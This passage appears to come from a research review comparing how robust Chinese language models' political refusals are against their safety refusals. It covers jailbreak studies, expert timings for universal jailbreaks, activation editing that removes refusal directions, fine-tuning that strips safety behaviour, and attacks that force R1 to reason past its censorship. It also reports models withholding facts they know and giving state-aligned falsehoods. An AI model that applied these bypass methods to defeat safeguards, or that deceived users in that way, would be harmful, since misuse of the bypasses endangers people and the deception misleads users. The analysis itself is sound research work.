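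The difference in attackers could easily account for that much. FAR.AI chose or wrote attacks for one particular model, and two of its three attacks used access that Liu and colleagues' program didn't have, while that program applied the same general library to every model. Wu, Li and Ni (2025), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, found that this difference matters for DeepSeek in particular. They tried seven attack methods on harmful requests and found that DeepSeek's models resisted some automated searches fairly well but were much more vulnerable to handwritten attacks. One of the searches that DeepSeek resisted explores a branching tree of rewordings, as Liu and colleagues' program does.

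Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to DeepSeek's architecture, which sends each piece of text through only a few specialised parts of the network. Their comparison with GPT models can't really establish this, since the two companies' models differ in many other ways. Whatever its cause, the pattern gives reason to expect that FAR.AI's hand-written attacks would succeed more often than Liu and colleagues' search, even on identical requests.

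The limit of 64 attempts matters as well. Suppose every attempt on DeepSeek had the same independent chance $p$ of succeeding. A recovery rate of 87.5% would then imply

$$1-(1-p)^{64}=0.875 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 3.2\%$$

and about 120 attempts would be enough to reach 98%. Real requests vary in difficulty, and the program learns as it goes, so this is only a rough illustration. It does show how a larger budget might close much of the gap without any change in the model.

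The scoring probably also makes the models look more robust than they are. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as failed even if their judge gave the answer 9 out of 10. They also counted a block by a provider's own content review as a refusal, so if such blocks stopped some of the disguised prompts, the models themselves may be weaker than the table suggests.

The gap is small, and the known differences mostly make the political figure look better, so the gap is poor evidence that political refusals are more robust. The two sets of requests may still differ in how easy they are to recover.

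### What the 144 requests ask for

More seriously, these requests may not test state-mandated refusals at all. Liu and colleagues' appendix lists eight categories with twelve prompts each: election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, ethnic persecution, surveillance, suppression of opposition, personality cults and democratic erosion. The appendix doesn't itemise the other 48 of the 144 requests. None of the eight categories covers banned history, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or the status of Taiwan.

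Most developers would want their models to refuse such requests even if no government required it, and it would be odd for the Chinese state to forbid some of them. The state runs its own surveillance and press censorship, so a Chinese model that won't help design a censorship system is probably not refusing on the state's behalf.

So most of these refusals are better described as safety refusals on political themes. If DeepSeek's 87.5% does differ from FAR.AI's 98–100%, DeepSeek most likely defends against one group of harmful requests slightly better than another.

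Liu and colleagues ran their attack test on the authoritarian requests. A better choice would have been the requests for help with lawful political activities, which DeepSeek and Kimi usually refused when the setting was China but not when it was abroad. Attacking those refusals would show whether the extra refusals that come from naming China are hard to remove. They may be unusually easy to remove, since nothing else about the requests is objectionable and slightly disguising the setting might be enough. They may also be hard to remove, if the developers trained the models specifically on that subject.

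### Attacks on censored subjects

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* is closer to the right subject matter. Its dataset, PSP (for "politically sensitive prompts"), contains 3,600 prompts. Half come from tweets that the platform or a government had blocked in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. The researchers made the other half by adapting the Promptfoo questions about China that Webster used to six countries, including China.

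Seven models received the prompts, first on their own and then inside a single fixed attack. The attack describes a hypothetical situation in which refusing appears to cause harm.

| Model | Refused plainly | Refused under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 62.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 25.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 21.8% |
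| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 29.7% |

The attack made Qwen, GPT-4o and Mixtral refuse *more* often. Qwen's 27-point rise is weak evidence that political refusals are robust, because GPT-4o's refusals rose by about as much without any state mandate. The models probably refused more often because the attack made an ordinary political question look like a manipulation attempt.

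The apparent collapse in Llama 3.1's refusal rate is mostly an artefact, because the rate leaves out the 88% of its replies under attack that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Two of the detailed figures for GPT-4o are identical to Qwen's, and GPT-4o's categories add up to only 92%, which suggests a copying error. The direction of GPT-4o's change is probably still right, but its exact size is doubtful.

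The DeepSeek row is less informative than its name suggests, because the model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Its refusal rate barely changed. That could mean that its refusals are stable, or that the attack made it answer some prompts it had refused and refuse others it had answered.

GPT-4o is the most useful model for comparison because Liu and colleagues also attacked it. The fixed attack raised its refusal rate by about 25 points, while their search overcame 81.4% of its refusals in English. The prompts were different, but the contrast shows that one failed attack proves little, because a search drops a disguise that backfires and tries another.

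The PSP researchers also tried a gentler rewording, extracting the topic of each prompt and asking only whether the model could answer questions about it. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 38.7% to 4.8%, GPT-4o's from 37.4% to 7.0%, and the distilled DeepSeek model's from 25.8% to 11.8%. These drops aren't recoveries, because agreeing to discuss a topic doesn't yet give the user any information. Still, most of the refusals seem to have depended on the pointed question and not on the topic alone. The distilled DeepSeek model kept nearly half of its refusals, a larger share than any other model whose replies were mostly intelligible.

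The evidence on subjects that the Chinese state actually bans is much thinner. In early 2025, the Internet Governance Project published an account by a researcher, not a computer scientist, who had questioned R1 by hand in Korean that January. The model hedged heavily at first. When asked whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, it acknowledged his authoritarian policies but added that the Chinese people supported him. As the questions became more pointed, it described forced labour and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, criticised the crackdown in Hong Kong, and finally gave a detailed account of Xi's "dictatorial" conduct.

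This was a single series of questions, so it gives no recovery rate. R1's first replies were closer to state-aligned answers than to refusals, so there was strictly nothing to recover. The last question also assumed that Xi was a dictator, and models often go along with a question's premise. The use of Korean may have helped too. Even so, the researcher obtained statements that a Chinese censor would certainly want to block, with only ordinary questions.

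Webster reached a similar conclusion about R1 with his own examples. Neither he nor the Korean-speaking researcher counted successes systematically, and both tested an early model. Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that R1's political restrictions were specially hardened, but they are much weaker evidence about the Chinese models of late 2026.

### How much robustness effort can buy

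A common explanation for the supposed gap is that Chinese developers work hard on the refusals their government cares about and neglect the rest. This is plausible only if effort can make a refusal robust, and the clearest evidence that it can comes from harm-prevention refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests leading models, partly by attacking them. Its experts record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. They had to invent a new attack to get past the second system's safeguards, which took more than seven hours.

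That comparison involves two systems, which could differ in many ways. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, compares refusals within a single model. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful categories.

Davies credits the difference to companies' deliberate investment in defending against a narrow set of dangerous requests. Greater intelligence is a poor alternative explanation. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance also differs between companies, and Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to break the safeguards on some recent models and five hours on others.

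Biology may have an advantage besides money. UK AISI notes that a category with few innocent uses is easier to defend, because blocking it does little harm to ordinary users. Few people need help with a dangerous pathogen, whereas many programmers have a legitimate reason to ask about software vulnerabilities. So some of the 30-fold difference may arise because a company can refuse all requests about dangerous pathogens while turning away few legitimate users.

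Much of the protection also comes from outside the model. Companies have added service filters built from classifiers, separate models that flag or block harmful conversations. The seven-hour result is for a whole system, including its filters, so it doesn't show that training alone can produce a refusal that lasts seven hours.

Better evidence about the model itself comes from OpenAI, which used new robustness training for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold. However, OpenAI explains in Astra's safety documentation that it rechecks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Some of the gain may therefore come from attacks it already knew about, and a new attack might do better.

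Even that kind of rechecking takes sustained work. To test its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. UK AISI's experts searched for universal jailbreaks. DeepSeek, by contrast, released V4-Pro while a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked on it. This difference in effort is only one possible reason for the difference in results.

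### The limits of heavy investment

By its December 2025 report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks even against the strongest defences, so such an attack may already take less than seven hours of expert time. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

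Anthropic, the company behind Claude, seems to agree that the current defences aren't good enough. Claude had the lowest recovery rate in all three languages in Liu and colleagues' test, and Anthropic has invested in classifiers to stop misuse. Yet *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a related six-week delay and linked it to safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

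As models become more capable, a single successful jailbreak can do more damage, so a failure rate that was tolerable for an older model may not be for a new one. The pause therefore doesn't mean that Claude's refusals have become weaker. It does show the limits of investment so far, which has made refusals hold up for hours instead of minutes but hasn't produced one that a developer can rely on completely.

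### Effort spent on political refusals

The within-model result from UK AISI shows how uneven a model's defences can be. If a company can make one subject 30 times harder to attack than another, a Chinese developer could in principle strengthen refusals about Tiananmen in the same way while leaving those about weapons and malware easy to bypass. Liu and colleagues' 144 requests about authoritarian politics would probably not reveal this difference.

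A developer under a censor could also refuse an entire subject, which would leave an attacker with fewer wordings that look harmless. Questions about 1989 have many innocent uses, such as schoolwork and journalism, and by UK AISI's reasoning this should make the subject hard to defend. But a company that fears its regulator more than its annoyed users can refuse all of these questions anyway. Chinese models already do this to some extent. DeepSeek, for example, once refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall.

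That is a reason to think robust political refusals are possible, and perhaps easier to build than robust safety refusals. It doesn't show that any Chinese developer has built them. Manual attacks on R1 suggest that DeepSeek hadn't in early 2025, and the later attack tests used the wrong requests to settle the question.

A more direct test would use one model and one attack on both kinds of request. FAR.AI's 15-minute jailbreak is a fixed piece of text, so researchers could apply it unchanged to weapons requests and to Webster's questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen, and compare the recovery rates. They would have to count state-aligned answers separately from recoveries.

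## What measurements inside the models show

Activation editing tests a refusal without depending on how well an attacker disguises the request. It also helps show whether political and safety refusals depend on the same parts of a model. If they do, an edit that disables one kind should also disable the other. Otherwise, one kind could survive simply because the edit targeted the other.

### Finding a direction and removing it

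A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, its signal for a word is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba), or a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a direction for a concept such as Chinese politics, researchers run the model on political questions and on similar questions about other topics. They average the signals for each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length one to get the direction $v$.

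For any signal $h$, the product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the signal points towards the concept. Researchers can then take that part away:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the part of the signal along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model now answers political questions that it used to refuse, its refusals depended on that part. If it keeps refusing, either the refusals depend on something else or the researchers estimated the direction badly. Values above 1 reverse the part along $v$. Since $h' \cdot v = (1-\alpha)(h \cdot v)$, setting $\alpha = 8$ makes it seven times as strong as the original, in the opposite direction.

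In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction accounted for refusals, and that removing it left a model mostly unable to refuse. If so, political and safety refusals would depend on the same direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although those for safety and content-policy refusals lay closer to each other than to those for refusals over a model's limited abilities. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests of all sorts, including harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that refusals share a core, while smaller parts shape the style of each. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) fits this quite well. Adding a direction for either "I don't know" refusals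 or safety refusals generally made models refuse more, but the choice of direction changed the reason they gave.

*Refusal Steering* also disputes the single-direction result because the ten largest numbers in its own direction made up only 1.9% of the total. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single direction can point partly along thousands of axes, just as northeast is partly north and partly east.

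### From detecting a subject to acting on it

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, March 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of political and safety signals. Frank studied nine small open-weight models, eight from Chinese developers and one, Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft. For each layer, he trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish political prompts from matched non-political ones using only the model's internal signals.

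The probes classified every prompt correctly in all nine models. But in the models where Frank checked, they also separated food from technology perfectly, and in Qwen3-8B they could even learn labels he had assigned at random. With 48 prompts and thousands of numbers for each, a classifier can always find some pattern that fits. Frank therefore trained the probes on five political subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models, compared with about 50% for random labels. He picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results, which inflates these figures a little. In a band of middle layers fixed beforehand, GLM-4 (from the Chinese company Zhipu) scored 79% and Phi-4-mini 83%, still well above chance.

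So these models do carry a general signal for sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Microsoft's model carries it too, so the signal doesn't come from censorship. What the models do with it varies enormously. Frank put the same 16 prompts in Chinese to four of them, once unedited and once with an unrelated direction removed, which left the pattern of answers unchanged. Human reviewers classified the resulting 32 answers from each model:

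| Model | Accurate | Official line | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B, distilled) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Frank calls the step from detection to behaviour "routing" and argues that developers install it in post-training. His best example is Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, which detects political content but refused none of his English prompts and only about 6% of the Chinese ones. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 English prompts in accurate detail but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese, so a lack of knowledge clearly doesn't explain its refusals. The evidence comes mostly from comparing finished models, so it can't show directly that post-training made the difference.

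In a second paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced where this step happens. In Qwen3-8B, the political signal has formed by layers 15 and 16. At layer 17, one attention head (a small component that moves information between words) appears to set off the refusal, and later heads strengthen it. When Frank disabled the layer-17 head, five of the six later heads he tested contributed less. The head's own effect is small. Replacing its signal with one from a harmless prompt closed only about 1% of the gap he was measuring, so it seems to trigger the refusal without controlling it by itself.

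Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B showed the same order of events at different layers. Phi's refusals of harmful requests also depended on many parts of the model. It refused 33 of 33 requests before any edit, 32 with one head disabled, and 8 after a change to ten heads in several layers. Refusals seem to depend on more parts in larger models. In four pairs of models from the same generation, the most influential head had less effect in the larger model, including at 72 billion parameters.

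The political refusals in Qwen and the safety refusals in Phi both appear to start at a localised trigger and grow stronger in later layers, so this spread across components gives political refusals no obvious advantage. It probably makes either kind harder to disable by changing a single component. It should offer less protection against removing a direction, because that edit acts on the combined signal of all the components.

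### Knowledge the models withhold

A developer could make a political refusal very robust by ensuring that the model never learned the facts, because no rewording or edit could then recover them. The evidence suggests that Chinese developers haven't done this.

For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. An American model supplied more than 1,500 facts that a good set of answers would contain, and another model checked them. Asked each question ten times, a small Qwen3 model produced 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honesty unrelated to China, such as a model admitting that it had misled someone, it produced 73%.

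The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have known them already. Examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than those written by a Western model. The censored models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's truthfulness almost as well as an uncensored American model did.

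No technique eliminated every false answer. The researchers also favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so the result is less certain for the most heavily restricted subjects. Even so, the models probably still contain most of the information they withhold. The same is probably true of dangerous knowledge, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro still had when FAR.AI jailbroke it. In both cases, the model has learned to refuse without losing the knowledge, so the refusal's robustness depends on how hard that learned behavior is to disrupt.

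### The angle between political and safety directions

Frank next asked whether the two habits share a direction. He compared directions using their cosine:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Frank derived the political direction from 24 pairs of prompts and the safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

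| Model | Political–safety cosine across layers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B, distilled) | −0.03 to 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B | −0.07 to 0.93 |

In four of the five models, the political and safety directions are nearly unrelated. In the fifth, GLM-4, their cosine was 0.93 in the early layers, but it fell to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero, when Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of prompts. The number of prompts also affects the result. Frank's estimate for Yi fell from 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts to 0.06 with 120 pairs.

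The low cosines don't establish that Chinese developers built censorship as a separate system, which an attack on safety refusals would miss. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so any two unrelated concepts would give roughly the same near-zero result. Phi-4-mini's cosine is as low as Qwen's, although Microsoft had no Chinese censorship to build into it.

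Frank derived one direction from political and non-political prompts and the other from harmful and harmless prompts, so both may mainly reflect what a request is about rather than what makes the model refuse it. The model could detect the two topics separately and still refuse through one shared mechanism. Finding out requires removing each direction and checking which refusals disappear.

### Removing the political direction

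Frank removed the political direction from four models. In three of them (GLM-4, the distilled DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini), he reports that the censorship went away and mostly factual answers took its place. Human reviewers classified 32 answers in each condition, pooled across the models:

| | Unedited | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
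| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive, following the official line | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Made up or off the subject | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

The answers were mostly factual both before and after the political edit, which raised the number of accurate answers from 15 to 17 out of 32. Including partly factual answers, the total rose from 20 to 24, while removing the *safety* direction raised it to 25. These three models hadn't been refusing much before the edit. In a related test of 48 prompts per model, the unedited GLM-4 refused five, Phi three and DeepSeek two. The panel therefore shows that the edit did little damage, but it can't show that it overcame a strong refusal.

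Qwen3-8B was the hardest of the four models to edit cleanly. With the political direction removed, it stopped refusing, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. In 39% it substituted the wrong event, describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen and Waterloo when asked about Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Another 20% had the right event but the wrong date. Frank's figure of 72% for made-up answers includes both of these errors, plus filler unrelated to the subject. A further 19% of answers were garbled.

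Frank's explanation is that the political direction in Qwen3-8B also carries facts about the events, so the edit erased both. That may be right, since the corresponding safety edit produced no wrong events. But he used strengths of $\alpha$ between 2 and 20, all of which reverse the political signal instead of just removing it, so some of the confusion may come from pushing the model into a state that never occurred in training. A weaker edit might produce better answers.

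An auditor who counted only refusals would call this edit a complete success, even though an answer about Pearl Harbor isn't a recovery. The companies that release "uncensored" versions of Qwen could make the same mistake unless they check the answers.

The edit's success also depends on how narrowly researchers define the direction. A direction that Frank built from Tiananmen prompts took refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. One built from eight subjects lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on a wider set of prompts only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. The Tiananmen result is the most impressive removal of a political refusal, but it may be a special case because Qwen3-8B consistently refused only that subject. In Frank's second paper, the model refused all eight Tiananmen prompts and only one of the other 112 prompts about Chinese politics.

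*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* removed the concept of politics from the internal signals of two American models, whose refusals no state had demanded. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of political prompts fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo 7B's fell from 21% to 9%. Some of the drop might reflect damage to the models, because the same technique made the safety filter LlamaGuard 3 fail on every prompt. Still, a refusal that depends on a political signal isn't necessarily state-mandated.

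### Removing the safety direction instead

Frank removed the safety direction from Qwen3-8B and asked it political questions. Across 48 answers, the model refused 35% of the time and evaded another 23%. When he removed the political direction instead, the refusals disappeared and only 1% of answers were evasive.

If this is right, a political refusal can survive an edit simply because the edit targeted something else. That would also help explain why people believe political refusals are more robust. Hobbyists often remove the safety direction from open-weight models and share the results. Someone who downloads one of these models and finds that it will discuss explosives but not Tiananmen could easily conclude that the political refusal is harder to remove, when the edit may not have targeted it.

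However, Frank gives no refusal rate for the unedited model on these questions, so the edit may have reduced refusals considerably and still left 35%. The answers also come from a range of edit strengths, and he reports that weak edits left most refusals in place. He seems to have used his early safety direction, which was based on eight pairs of prompts. Its cosine similarity with the better estimate from 120 pairs was only 0.19 to 0.44, and he warns against trusting directions from so few prompts. An edit along a badly estimated safety direction might leave many safety refusals intact too, so comparing the two kinds of refusal would require a count of the safety refusals that remained.

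Elsewhere in the same paper, Frank writes that removing the safety direction *does* remove political censorship in Qwen3-8B. He suggests, as an interpretation, that the two kinds of refusal may converge at a later stage. But the claim that censorship was removed is hard to reconcile with 58% of answers still refusing or evading. Perhaps the stronger edits worked and the weaker ones didn't, but the pooled figures don't show the results for each edit strength.

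Casademunt and colleagues tested something similar on versions of Qwen3 from which other people had already removed the safety direction. Removing it was not among the most effective ways of getting truthful answers, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that the models tended to answer falsely, so there were few refusals to remove. They expect the same edit to "largely remove censorship" on questions that the models always refuse, though they didn't test this. If they are right, state-aligned answers would survive the removal of a safety direction better than open refusals do.

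### Edits that remove one kind and spare the other

In *Refusal Steering*, researchers at Multiverse Computing tried to remove political refusals from three Qwen models while leaving safety refusals alone. They measured political refusals on 340 prompts about China and safety refusals on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. A judging model counted state-aligned answers and deflections, as well as open refusals, as political refusals.

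| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Safety refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80B | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen3-Next, 4B, reasoning | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Next, 4B, non-reasoning | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

The result from the large model is strong evidence against the idea that political refusals are especially hard to remove. The edit eliminated about three quarters of them and no safety refusals on the benchmark. Some of the remaining 24% may be reasonable, since a few of the prompts ask for help with insurrection. The main drawback was a loss of general ability, as the model's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 77% to 68%.

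Only one of the eight combinations of method and data that the researchers tried on the large model separated the two kinds of refusal cleanly. The other seven reduced its safety refusals by 7 to 18 points. The successful combination used a much more varied set of ordinary prompts for contrast, including mathematics, code and casual conversation, and a more careful way of calculating the direction. In the non-reasoning 4B model, even that combination removed nearly half of the safety refusals. The researchers suspect that small models represent all refusals in similar ways, while larger ones represent them separately. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence comes from only one large model and two small ones.

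They also reversed the edit to make the large model refuse *more* political questions. A moderate edit raised refusals on world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary prompts. When they tried to raise refusals towards 100%, the model began refusing most ordinary prompts as well. One would expect this if political refusals have their own trigger but share some machinery with refusals in general.

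*White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* describes an independent researcher's attempt to remove both kinds of refusal from the same model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, using one family of edits, which makes it possible to compare how hard each kind is to remove. In English, the share of prompts on which Kimi showed pro-government bias fell from around half to 7%. Most of the remaining failures were on requests for illegal acts against the Chinese government, such as sabotage, and are better described as safety refusals. Political restrictions that weren't also about harm had almost disappeared.

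The edits worked much less well on safety refusals and on pro-government bias in Chinese than on pro-government bias in English. The researcher guesses that the English bias was added artificially, whereas a refusal to do harm draws on many sources in a model's training.

The evidence is thin. The researcher was a former trader who had been studying AI safety for about a month, and the account gives no figures for either safety refusals or Chinese-language bias. The political and harmful prompts came from different collections, so they may have differed in difficulty. The safety refusals could also be overcome, since Kimi answered harmful requests in detail once the researcher manipulated its input as well. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that tried to remove both kinds of refusal from one model, and the political refusals were easier to remove, at least in English.

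The Chinese-language result is worth testing properly. A model might learn the official account of events from the Chinese text it first trained on, in which case there would be no separate political restriction to remove. Such bias could survive an edit that easily removes a refusal.

### From refusals to official answers

Some developers may be relying less on refusals. Frank gave several generations of Qwen 16 accusatory or provocative prompts in Chinese. A judging model scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party talking points), and the average excluded refusals.

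| Model | Released | Refused | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, refusals fell from 25% to zero while the score reached its maximum. Frank concludes that the control hasn't weakened, but that counting refusals no longer detects it.

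He is right that such a count would miss it, but the evidence for the trend is much weaker. Refusals rose before they fell, and the fall consists of four answers. If two models were equally likely to refuse, a gap of four refusals in 16 versus none in 16 would still occur about one time in ten. Frank's own data show how misleading small samples can be. Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matched questions about the West when tested with eight prompts, but only 9 points more often with 32.

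The scores have problems too, because they were already close to the maximum in 2025 and no human checked them. In another part of the study, the same judging model labelled 43 answers as evasive in the party's favour, and a human reviewer agreed with only 14 of those labels. The newer Qwen3.8 Max still refused most of Liu and colleagues' requests for help with political activity in China.

The change would matter for robustness because an edit that removes refusals has nothing to remove from a model that never refuses. But the early signs are that official answers aren't harder to dislodge. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal signals of Qwen3-8B with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that looks for features present in only one of two models. Without searching for anything political, they found a feature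 in Qwen that they labelled "CCP alignment". Turning it up or down changed both how much the model censored and how closely it followed the party's account. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but this isn't independent confirmation because DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B.

The same method found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. This suggests that restrictions a company adopts for legal reasons can produce features as distinct as those from government censorship.

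Dislodging official answers may not require editing the model. Casademunt and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model from the generation that Frank scored at 5.00, on their questions about censored subjects. Its answers were mostly inaccurate or incomplete at first, but became much more truthful when the researchers put 16 unrelated factual questions and answers earlier in the conversation.

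## What survives further training and distillation

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and most people who do so aren't thinking about refusals. A bank, for example, might train a model to read contracts. This training changes the weights, and nothing in the process protects behaviors that the training examples don't cover. A refusal can therefore disappear by accident, or remain in a product without its maker knowing. Attacks can't test for either outcome, because they try to defeat the refusal without changing the weights.

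Inherited refusals matter more as Chinese models spread. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, cites a finding that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. (Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples.)

### Training safety refusals away

The standard demonstration for safety refusals is now almost two years old. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a FAR.AI study, fine-tuned four models to answer harmful requests. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro were proprietary models that customers could fine-tune through their developers. The fourth was the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

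Before the fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request in StrongREJECT, a standard collection of harmful requests. None scored above 6% for harmfulness, which measures how specific and convincing the help is. After it, all four scored above 80%. For GPT-4o and Claude, only 100 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful.

Murphy and colleagues also added a jailbreak phrase to the prompts in both training and testing, so the result measures the combined effect of the phrase and the training. High scores can also be misleading. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. The researchers read the outputs of the version they reported and found that most were detailed. The models did not consistently refuse any type of harmful request. Across more than 30 variants of the attack, they answered even the most-refused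 request seven times.

People no longer need to do this work themselves, because stripped versions of open-weight models are easy to download. In a pilot published in July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers asked 27 models for help with terrorism, making each request once and without trying to jailbreak them. The models refused outright in 57% of replies. Two models that outsiders had already stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The pilot included no questions about censored subjects, so it doesn't show whether the stripped models had kept any political refusals.

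All of this was deliberate, but safety behaviour can also weaken by accident. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* cites experiments in which training on harmless data weakened it. If political refusals survived ordinary customisation intact, they would be more robust than safety refusals in at least this respect.

### 10,030 questions that R1 wouldn't answer properly

To study political refusals, researchers need prompts that a model refuses only for political reasons. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found an existing list of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. It is almost certainly the list of prompts that R1 refused in Webster's audit, because the two are the same size. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, an American model, also refused about 83% of these prompts, because many asked for something harmful. The 85% refusal rate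 that Webster reported for R1 is therefore much weaker evidence of state censorship than it looks.

Naseh and colleagues made a cleaner list. They took 96 topics from an archive of material deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions about them, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. They dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the ones that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 questions in English. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. It answered the other 97.3% with stock statements praising China, so the list mostly captures state-aligned answers.

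The list was built to include only topics that R1 censors, so R1's 100% censorship rate on it is uninformative on its own. But on a fresh set of 30 questions per topic, R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics.

These restrictions were easy to get past. R1 had skipped its usual written reasoning when it censored a question, so Naseh and colleagues used an attack that pushed it to start reasoning. It then gave full answers to 97.86% of thousands of questions on subjects that Chinese censors delete. Cisco's attack on the same model had a similar success rate, 100%, on harmful requests. The two attacks were different, and the one Naseh and colleagues used needs control over how the model's reply begins, which an ordinary chat user doesn't have. Still, R1's political restrictions can't have been specially hardened if they failed this often. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise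 or translate censored articles, without any attack, they found no censorship.

Retraining removed the restrictions, at least on this list of 10,030 questions. The American search company Perplexity trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776, which censored none of the questions.

The retrained model seems to have lost some accuracy that the attack preserved. Naseh and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare R1-1776's answers to 600 of the questions with those the attack had got out of the original R1. One judged the original more accurate 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. These comparisons don't show how many answers were wrong, but one of R1-1776's answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

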